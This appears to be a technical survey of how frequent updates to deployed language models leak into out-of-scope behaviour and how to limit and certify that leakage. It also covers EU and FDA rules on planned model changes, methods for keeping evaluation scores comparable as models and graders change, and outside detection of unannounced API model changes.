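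The table shows the results of the researchers' attempts to reduce leakage in Qwen2.5-7B. The medical gain is the rise in accuracy on medical questions, and the policy gain is the rise in the share of science and technology stories filed under Business, both in percentage points.

| Method | Medical gain | Medical leakage | Policy gain | Policy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 2.2 | 9.9% | 82.7 | 21.8% |
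| Learning rate and training length with least leakage | 0.6 | 4.2% | 81.5 | 12.1% |
| Adapter at a quarter of its strength | 2.5 | 4.8% | 35.8 | 4.4% |
| Penalty on the size of the update | 3.5 | 6.7% | 81.5 | 10.8% |
| Replay of the incumbent's decisions | 2.3 | 6.5% | 83.9 | 6.6% |
| KL penalty on general chat text | 1.9 | 8.4% | 83.9 | 19.8% |
| KL penalty on the training prompts, weak | 2.1 | 5.3% | 80.3 | 4.5% |
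| KL penalty on the training prompts, strong | 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.4 | 1.4% |
| Anchoring, weak | 2.2 | 3.3% | 84.3 | 1.6% |
| Anchoring, strong | 2.0 | 1.4% | 82.3 | 1.1% |

For the small medical update, several remedies came fairly close to matching anchoring (explained below). The difference was clearer for the policy update. A strong penalty on the training prompts almost stopped the leakage, but it also stopped the model from learning the policy, because its answers have to change on those prompts. Limiting the size of the update didn't work well either, since even a small change can tip a near-tie. The comparison doesn't include O-LoRA or other methods that give each update its own directions in the weights.

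### Anchoring

Anchoring adds distillation from the incumbent model, on a set of stored prompts, to the training on the new task. Its KL term covers only the token that states the decision, and the weight on that term determines how strong the anchoring is. The prompts need no labels, and the LoRA experiments used 16 of them in each training step.

The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Strong anchoring cut leakage from 15.9% to 2.5% for the medical update and from 30.5% to 2.0% for the policy update. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, caused less leakage than supervised LoRA training in every matched comparison, as its milder forgetting would suggest, but its leakage still ranged from 5.0% to 27.3%. With anchoring, it ranged from 1.2% to 4.3%.

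The stored prompts have to resemble live requests in format more than in topic. Multiple-choice questions from other collections worked nearly as well as ones from the test traffic, while general chat text barely helped. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths. The training changed the substance of 36.3% of the model's short answers to factual questions. Anchoring on multiple-choice prompts reduced this only to 29.4%. Adding prompts that called for written answers cut it to 12.3%, and the model kept its full gain in maths.

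Anchoring also needs a low enough learning rate. When the researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions at a learning rate of 0.00001, leakage was 12.2% even with strong anchoring. Cutting the rate to a tenth of that and using four times as many stored prompts per step reduced leakage to 1.7%. Anchoring worked less well on Mistral-7B, where leakage mostly stayed above 5% even after several adjustments.

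Anchoring requires extra computation. Full fine-tuning took under three minutes without it, about seven with 16 stored prompts per step and more than 20 with 64. Anchoring can also reduce the intended improvement. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, plain LoRA raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while anchored versions raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's smaller medical gain, and both models kept the large policy change.

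A company could avoid leakage altogether by sending only in-scope requests to the candidate and all others to the incumbent. But the judge model that sorted the requests identified only 63% to 77% of the in-scope ones, so this approach lost 10% to 25% of the intended change. The company would also have to serve both models.

### How many requests a certificate needs

A certificate is a statement that leakage is at most ε, with a stated chance of error. Suppose the true leakage is 2%. The chance of seeing no changed decisions in n out-of-scope requests is then 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. Even with the best possible test, it therefore takes about 149 requests to certify that an update with no leakage is within a 2% limit, at a 5% chance of error.

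Usama and Qadir use two anytime-valid tests. One works only for a tolerance fixed in advance, while the other, a confidence sequence, covers every tolerance at once. This table gives the median number of out-of-scope requests each needed in simulations to certify leakage of at most 2%.

| True leakage | Test for a fixed tolerance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 175 | 455 |
| 0.5% | 385 | 910 |
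| 1% | 1,070 | 2,340 |
| 1.5% | 5,310 | 10,350 |

The number of requests needed rises steeply as leakage approaches the tolerance. The requests don't need labels, so a busy product can collect thousands quickly. The main cost is running both versions on them.

None of the plain LoRA updates to the two main models earned a certificate, even at 5%. The anchored medical, legal and policy updates all earned one on both models, after 200 to 1,750 requests. All six earned it again when the researchers retrained them with new random seeds and tested them on 11,951 questions held back until the end.

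An update that does very little can earn a certificate more easily. In further tests on the held-back questions, three certified medical updates had gains that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A company therefore also needs a test with correct answers to show that the update achieved its purpose.

Low average leakage can also hide severe damage to a small group of requests. With anchoring, the update that taught Qwen false facts had 5.3% leakage overall, but it changed 89% of decisions on closely related facts that it should have left alone. Requests about these facts made up only 3.6% of the traffic. A company should therefore certify important groups separately, as with DISCERN's slices. The guarantee also covers only traffic like the sample, and the experiments did not test how well it holds as real traffic changes.

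### Why the guarantee weakens over many updates

Let ℓₜ be the share of all traffic that update t changes outside its own declared scope. After T updates, consider the requests that lie outside every scope declared so far. The share of traffic that consists of such requests and now gets a different decision from the original model's is at most

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T.

If the first and last versions disagree on a request, at least one update in between must have changed the decision. The share of requests on which they disagree is therefore at most the sum of the shares changed by each update. If each update may unintentionally change up to a share ε of decisions, the limit after T updates is T · ε, which reaches 100% after 1/ε updates and then rules out nothing. With a tolerance of 5%, that takes 20 updates, or about five months for a company that updates weekly and about four days for one that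 updates every five hours.

Actual drift is usually much smaller than the summed limits, because the sum assumes that each update changes decisions on different requests and that no decision changes back. Usama and Qadir applied medical, legal, policy and factual updates in a row, with anchoring. Total drift outside all four scopes was 4.3% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% without anchoring. The summed limits for the anchored models were 12.0% and 17.6%, but comparing the final version directly with the original gave limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. A company that keeps its original checkpoint can therefore get a much tighter guarantee by comparing the updated model with it directly.

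Even a direct comparison covers less traffic as the declared scopes accumulate. Twelve updates with non-overlapping scopes of 8% of traffic each would leave only 4% outside all of them.

The company also needs fresh requests for each test. If it uses one set of requests to choose which candidate to release, the next version depends on that choice, so a certificate based on the same set is valid only with a much stricter error limit.

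### When a model disagrees with itself

The same model can give different answers to the same question, even if it always picks its most probable token. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch can change how the hardware rounds its calculations. The self-disagreement floor is how often this changes the model's decision. On multiple-choice questions it was between 0.4% and 1.2% for the six models, so Usama and Qadir could not certify leakage much below 1%.

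The floor is higher for longer outputs. The table shows how often the medical update changed decisions or answers outside its scope, listing Qwen2.5-7B first and Llama-3.1-8B second. For factual answers and chat, a larger language model judged whether the substance had changed. The anchoring was strong in the multiple-choice and chat rows and weak in the other two.

| Type of output | Same model, different batches | Plain update | Anchored update |
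|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice decision | 0.7%, 0.9% | 9.9%, 15.9% | 1.4%, 2.5% |
| Final answer to a maths problem | 4.0%, 6.8% | 8.0%, 16.1% | 6.0%, 12.5% |
| Short factual answer | 5.2%, 4.6% | 46.5%, 48.5% | 20.1%, 26.4% |
| Open-ended chat | 21.4%, 11.4% | 42.2%, 51.3% | 24.3%, 31.9% |

In a long chat response, one different token near the start can change everything after it. The floor was 11% to 21%, so even the unchanged model could not be certified at 5% or 10%. The researchers did not check the judge's decisions against human judgments, so some of these differences may be the judge's mistakes.

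Software that gives identical results for every batch size would remove the floor, but probably wouldn't make it possible to certify that an update left open-ended chat unchanged. When the researchers added an adapter with tiny random weights and kept the batches the same, 23% of Qwen's chat responses and 28% of Llama's still changed in substance. They suggest measuring how much more an update changes responses than a random adapter does, or reducing each response to a decision, such as whether the model refused. On 720 unsafe prompts, the plain medical update changed that decision in 1.4% to 2.1% of cases, compared with a floor of 0.3% to 1.0%.

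### What the EU AI Act accepts

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

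Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes to the system and its performance "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). The Act's preamble makes clear that the first assessment must also have covered the changes (European Commission, *Recital 128*), so a general statement that the model will learn from its users is not enough.

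The article sets no limit on leakage and prescribes no test for it. CERRE notes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but that the line between a routine update and a substantial modification is still unclear. In one of its examples, an employer regularly retrains a recruitment system on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift the system's accuracy for different groups of people. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

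Providers can choose how broadly to describe future changes, much as a developer can declare a large scope to avoid leakage. A well-defined plan can also miss effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to predict the risks of surgery and another to warn when patients get worse afterwards. The warning system uses the risk predictions to set its alarm thresholds. An update that improves the predictions and follows the declared plan could still make the unchanged warning system less reliable.

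The exception matters little for most chat and coding assistants, because they aren't sold as high-risk systems and so have no conformity assessment to use as a baseline. But a company that turns a general assistant into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The wording of Article 43(4) above is from the Act as adopted in 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act on 8 July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so providers should check the amended text before relying on the exception. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under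 EU safety laws.

### What the US accepts for medical devices

US law has a more detailed arrangement, but only for medical devices. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

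The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts, which describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. FDA training slides specify that the assessment should consider the changes together as well as one by one.

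In the previous edition, the FDA (2024) considered a change consistent with a plan only if the plan specified the change and the manufacturer carried it out by the authorised method, which includes meeting performance criteria fixed in advance. This applies both to updates that engineers approve and to updates that software makes automatically. If a retrained model misses the criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before using it. Departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, notes that an approved device must also remain safe and effective after the change.

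A leakage limit could be one of the performance criteria in such a plan. For example, the manufacturer of a device that classifies skin lesions could declare an update for one type of lesion and certify that decisions about the other types rarely change. The manufacturer would still have to show that the new decisions about the first type are medically sound.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most of the manufacturers had no such plan.

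## Keeping scores comparable when the model changes every week

A company that updates its model every week also needs to know whether this month's version is better than last year's. It usually has scores for both, but from different times. A lower score can mean that the model got worse, that requests got harder, or that the company changed the test questions or the grader.

### Running a frozen model beside every new one

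Engineers can separate these causes by keeping an old checkpoint as a reference and running it beside each new version. Everything about the reference has to stay fixed, including its standing instructions, its sampling settings and the software that runs it. Engineers should also store its answers so a new grader can mark them again. In this invented example, each row changes one thing from the row above.

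| Model | Requests | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January version | January | Old | 80% |
| January version, same answers | January | New | 77% |
| January version | June | New | 74% |
| June version | June | New | 78% |

The new grader lowered the score by 3 points and the harder requests lowered it by another 3, while the model's improvement raised it by 4. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would suggest that five months of updates had made the model 2 points worse. For a test with stored questions, a new question set would replace the June requests.

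The split between causes is approximate. If the new grader is especially strict about long coding tasks, and users sent more of those in June, the second loss of 3 points comes partly from the grader. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both answered the same requests and the same grader scored them, although the June version might gain less on January's requests.

A reference model eventually gets almost every new question wrong, and its score is no longer much use for measuring their difficulty. Before that happens, engineers should choose a newer reference and run both for several weeks, so that scores from before and after the switch can be compared.

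### Weekly tests over a year

Frequent testing makes a false alarm very likely. Suppose a model never changes, and the company tests it every week on fresh questions with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The company should expect two or three false alarms a year. Cutting each test's false-alarm rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but a drop in score must then reach about 3.3 standard errors, instead of 2, to raise an alarm. Anytime-valid tests avoid the problem by combining the evidence from all the weeks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a common alternative, repeating a conventional test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

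Weekly tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose each update lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and the weekly comparison has a standard error of 0.5. A conventional test would flag the loss in only about 6% of weeks, compared with 2.5% if nothing had changed. After 52 updates, the model would have lost 10.4 points.

As with refusal rates, comparing the current version with a fixed older one shows the accumulated loss. After ten updates the loss is 2 points, or four standard errors. The standard error will probably grow as the model changes, because the two versions will disagree on more questions. If they disagree on 20% of 2,000 questions instead of 5%, the standard error doubles to 1 point, but the loss after a year is still more than ten times the standard error.

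If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one, quality can decline over a series of approvals. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software, using two measures: the share of sick patients detected and the share of healthy patients cleared. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated from one update to the next, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values.

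Comparing updates only with the original version can let a model get worse after it has improved. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By then the original was so easy to beat that the policy did about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues controlled bio-creep by requiring each update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. Their guarantee assumes that the patient population stays the same, and a company with hundreds of versions may find so many comparisons impractical. It could instead compare each candidate with the current version, the original and the best version so far.

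### How choosing versions wears out a test

The best version so far may have scored highest partly by luck. If 20 candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 points too high. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They studied searches for the best prompt and found that reporting the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. They recommend finishing the search, fixing a shortlist and scoring it on questions not used in the search.

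The bias gets worse when engineers use each result to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and random labels, so any classifier would be 50% accurate on new data. Their simulated analyst combined 500 input features that correlated with the labels in both sets into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the test set.

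Thresholdout is a method that limits what an analyst learns from hidden test data. If a model's scores on the training and test data are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the program returns the test score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In one experiment, this prevented overfitting. A company could use the method with two sets of questions, one open to its engineers and one hidden.

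*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions, publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains that without such a rule, the worst-case error after k tests on the same n questions grows like √(k/n). Updating every five hours instead of weekly raises k from 52 to about 1,750 a year, which makes this error 5.8 times as large. The Ladder's bound grows like (log k / n)^(1/3), so it rises by only about a quarter.

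These are worst cases, and a company's engineers aren't attacking their own test. Blum and Hardt analysed the submissions to a real competition and found little overfitting even with ordinary scoring. The Ladder is also better for choosing training settings than for monitoring, because it repeats the old best score when a new version does worse, which would hide a decline.

### How test questions enter the training data

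A company that trains on conversations can collect test questions without meaning to. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls this indirect data leaking. A researcher who tests a chatbot sends it the questions along with instructions for answering them, and the company may then train on that conversation. These copies are harder to find than copies on web pages because users shorten or reword them. If the researcher also tells the model which answers were wrong, the feedback reveals part of the answer key. A leak in one language can also help the model answer the same question in another, according to *TRUCE* (2024).

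*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how completely a model can memorise a public test. When researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base one question from a science test, the model answered it and then wrote out more of the test's questions in their original order, with the correct answers. It also reproduced the worked solutions to a set of school maths problems. These outputs don't reveal whether the model learned the questions from conversations, web pages or another source.

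A company can protect its own test by keeping the questions private, leaving test sessions out of its training logs and searching each new batch of logs for the questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests putting a random string in each question and checking later whether the model can complete it. This catches copies of whole files, but a user who pastes in a single question will probably leave the string out.

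The frozen reference provides another check. Suppose it scores 70% on old questions and 64% on newly written ones, while the candidate scores 76% and 65%. The candidate is 6 points better on the old questions but only 1 point better on the new ones, so it may have memorised some of the old ones.

Asking about events after a model's training cutoff avoids memorisation, but the cutoff keeps moving if the model trains every week. A question written on Monday may be in the training data by Friday. One solution is to test each candidate on requests that arrived after its cutoff, and only then release those requests for training. Each batch is then used as a test only once, and some batches will be harder than others, so the reference model has to answer the same requests.

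### Linking old and new tests

Replacing worn-out questions makes scores from different years hard to compare. As *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out, the same score on two different sets of questions can represent different levels of ability. Designers of school exams handle this with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

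1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Suppose last year's model has an ability of 1. It correctly answers 73% of the old questions, which have difficulty 0, but only 50% of the new ones. A score of 50% means ability equals difficulty, so the new questions have difficulty 1. This year's model correctly answers 62% of the new questions, which gives it an ability of 1.5. Its score is 11 points lower than last year's 73%, but the model has improved and would have correctly answered 82% of the old questions.

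Linking scores on an old test to scores on a new one requires either that the same models answer both or that the new test keeps some old questions, called anchor items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that linking is easier for language models than for people, because every model can answer every question.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested linking on results from about 400 models. They estimated the difficulty of the first set of questions, chose a varied sample as anchors and permanently fixed their values. Whenever they added a new set, they estimated its difficulty on the scale the existing anchors defined. With 100 anchors per set, they predicted a model's score on a full set to within 2 to 3 points on average.

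That is accurate enough to compare versions a year apart but not to detect a weekly change of 0.2 points. The method also needs results from many different models. On one collection of tests, 25 models were too few and about 100 gave reliable results, while on another, 25 were enough. Fifty-two weekly versions of one model are probably too similar to be enough, but a company can add results from openly released models.

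The anchors also have to keep their difficulty. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) assumes only that their difficulty stays the same on average, so individual anchors can change if the changes cancel out. Leaks don't cancel out, because they all make questions easier for the models trained on them. Engineers should therefore drop any anchor on which new models suddenly improve much more than on the others. They also need to add harder questions as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates questions near a model's level when the anchors are too easy or too hard to measure it well.

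### Keeping some users on an old version

A company can measure how a year of updates has affected users by keeping a randomly chosen group of them, called a long-term holdout, on an old version. Offline tests can't measure this. Suppose users complete 80% of their tasks and each update lowers that rate by 0.05 percentage points. An A/B test of one update would need about 10 million sessions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. After 26 updates the total loss is 1.3 points, and about 15,000 independent sessions per group would give the same chance of detecting it.

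Users may give a better model larger tasks, so two groups of users with different models could have equal success rates even though one model is much better. Engineers can check this by running both models on a sample of requests from each group.

Some holdout users may leave because they don't get the improvements. If the most demanding users leave first, those who remain will make the old version look better than it is. The company therefore has to measure departures as an outcome and choose a new holdout group every few months. It also has to send safety fixes to everyone, including the holdout group. A second group that stays on the old version for only a month would help separate lasting effects from users' first reaction to a change.

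### When the grader changes

Many companies use a language model to grade answers, and the provider may update or withdraw that model. Anthropic alone released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026).

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade the same 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each of the five version changes in the study shifted the average score by more than chance could explain.

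| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' essay scores fall sharply, even if their writing had not changed. The usual check, correlation with human scores, would barely detect such differences in strictness. All twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Grading each essay several times with the same model made the scores more consistent but no closer to the human ones.

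The remedy is to have the old and new graders mark the same stored answers. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. Adjusting each grader's average to match 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline, leaving a typical error of about 7 points. Individual grades were still unreliable. With a pass mark of 600, one strict grader failed 56% of all essays when the human scores would have passed them. After the adjustment, it wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed 16%.

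Adjusting the average works only if the new grader still ranks answers similarly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as graders of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in version 3.1's top group dropped out of that group. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading a few reviews might not have noticed the fault. Mistral Small 3.2 did not have this problem when grading code.

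Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new grader with about 200 calls on stored examples. If only the average has moved, engineers can correct for the shift. If the ranking has changed, they have to grade the old answers again, and if the grader gives most answers the same score, they shouldn't use it. The stored examples need to resemble ordinary work. Gemma 4 graded 0.30 standard deviations more strictly than Gemma 3 on examples the researchers had selected as anchors, but only 0.11 more strictly on a broader set, a difference that could be chance.

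Li built a monitor that makes this check continuously. The current grader regularly re-marks a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. A worse product can't affect those answers, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. If these scores set off an alarm before the product's scores do, or soon afterwards, the monitor attributes the problem to the grader. It correctly identified an unannounced change of grader in all 60 runs, and a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs where the stricter prompt had also disturbed the product's scores. But if the product and the grader get worse together, the monitor identifies only the grader problem, so engineers have to repair the grader and then test the product again.

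If a grader's weights are openly released, a company can keep a copy and avoid unexpected updates. The grader may eventually be too weak to judge a much better model, but the company can choose when to replace it and can grade the reference model's stored answers with both the old and new graders before switching.

### Failures that no score reveals

Some faults don't change any of the scores a company tracks. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, and judged that the monitoring in place had missed 53% of them. These incidents aren't a random sample, so the figure doesn't estimate how often AI systems fail silently.

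In one of Bajaj's cases, a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning, replaced each token's importance ratio with the average for the whole answer in one part of the calculation. The gradients were wrong, but the loss fell as usual and the model seemed to improve. A contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with another model's published specification. In a different case, a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of tests while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

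Engineers can check their weekly tests by including a checkpoint they have deliberately damaged, for instance by training it on some wrong or very repetitive answers. If the tests don't flag it, they would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. Engineers can also include an identical copy of the deployed model to see how often the tests raise a false alarm.

### Benchmarks for models that learn after release

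Most benchmarks score a model once, so they can't measure how well it learns from use. A few newer ones give the model a series of tasks with feedback in between. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent completes a task and is then told either whether it succeeded or what the right answer was. The benchmark measures whether the agent does better on later tasks. The feedback is always correct, unlike users' reactions.

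*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) uses Rubric Feedback Bench, in which a model attempts three related tasks in a row and writes notes on feedback from a simulated judge. After two rounds of feedback, models with notes did at least as well as models that criticised and revised their own work on each task. Each model worked through only 15 tasks in total, so the benchmark measures very early learning. Kongsilp cites a third benchmark, MemoryBench, which covers memory and continual learning.

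*Learning on the Job* and Rubric Feedback Bench keep the model's weights frozen and store what it learns as text, so their results don't show how much a model would forget or drift if a company trained it on the same feedback. CLaaS updates the weights, but on only one kind of task.

A benchmark for weekly training would need a long stream of varied requests, some with mistaken or misleading feedback. After each update, it would test the model on requests not yet used for training, earlier kinds of request, and abilities the stream never used. Running a frozen copy of the starting model on the same stream would show how much of any change in score came from learning and how much from easier or harder requests.

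## Detecting and reporting changes from outside the company

People outside a company can't run its old checkpoints beside its new ones. They have to judge from what the service returns, and a change in the answers may have several causes.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

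| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tells prime from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts "happy numbers" (a puzzle about sums of squared digits) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-3.5 improved on both maths tests over the same months, but many readers took the paper's first version as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

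Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do if prompted in the right way, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. The first version of the maths test used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so testing only primes had made a change in guessing look like a collapse in ability. They also objected that the coding test failed the June model for adding text around its code, without checking whether the code was correct.

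The figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, which added composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on primes and rose from 70.4% to 99.8% on composites. The March model now did better than guessing, probably because many of the new composites had small factors such as 2 and 5, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. With the extra text removed from the code, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% for the March model to 70% for the later one.

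The happy-number test is the clearest evidence that a habit had changed. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 followed it in March, writing 2,164 characters on average, but in June it wrote an average of 10. Without the instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%, so the June version was no worse at answering immediately. Its score on the original prompt fell sharply because it stopped following an instruction that had helped. It may still have been able to work through the puzzle, but no prompt in the experiment made it do so.

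Whether the model had lost an ability or only stopped using it made little difference to a developer whose product relied on that prompt, since the product stopped working either way, as Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out. But the remedy differs, because a new prompt can recover an unused ability, while recovering a lost one requires a different model.

### Tracking the probability of one token

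Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had openly dated. Detecting unannounced changes requires regular tests, and repeating full benchmarks every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test for endpoints, the addresses through which other companies' programs send requests to a model. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records these log-probabilities.

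They vary slightly from request to request, for the same reason that a model can disagree with itself when the server groups requests differently. The test therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log-probability over the responses, and compares the averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second period, and n is the number of different tokens. Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.58 and another's from −1.20 to −1.06. Then S is (0.08 + 0.14)/2 = 0.11. To check whether chance could explain this difference, a program pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often S is at least 0.11. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the splits, the test reports a change.

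The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such tests can find. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it on between 1 and 512 real conversations, with or without LoRA, by deleting some of its weights, or by adding noise to them. The researchers applied it to five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the table, accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The costs are for hourly testing over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

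| Test | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of text (model equality testing) | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA updates were much harder for every method to detect because they moved the weights far less. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. But the experiment used the same very low learning rate for both, and a company that trains adapters at a higher rate would make larger changes that are easier to detect.

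Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. Two others didn't reply.

The researchers reported no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI changed nothing. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and far outside its usual range. At an S of 1.0, token probabilities have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so many small updates would have gone unreported.

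### Detecting changes from text alone

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. An update can easily change the outcome of a near-tie, and border inputs are extreme cases.

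The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. The model should then always choose its most probable token, but on a border input, where the top tokens are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences change which one it picks. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model gives the same token every time.

B3IT first sends many short prompts three times each and keeps five that produced more than one answer. It samples each of the five prompts 50 times as a reference, and later checks each with only three new samples. If an unchanged model gives two tokens equally often, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance that the samples match on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

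On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while comparing longer samples of text reached 0.88 for $67. On live services, the researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. They checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a 14-billion-parameter model.

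Providers can make both methods harder to use, even without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the October 2026 version of its interface, so B3IT can't set it to zero there. Some services also hide a model's reasoning, which contains the first tokens it generates.

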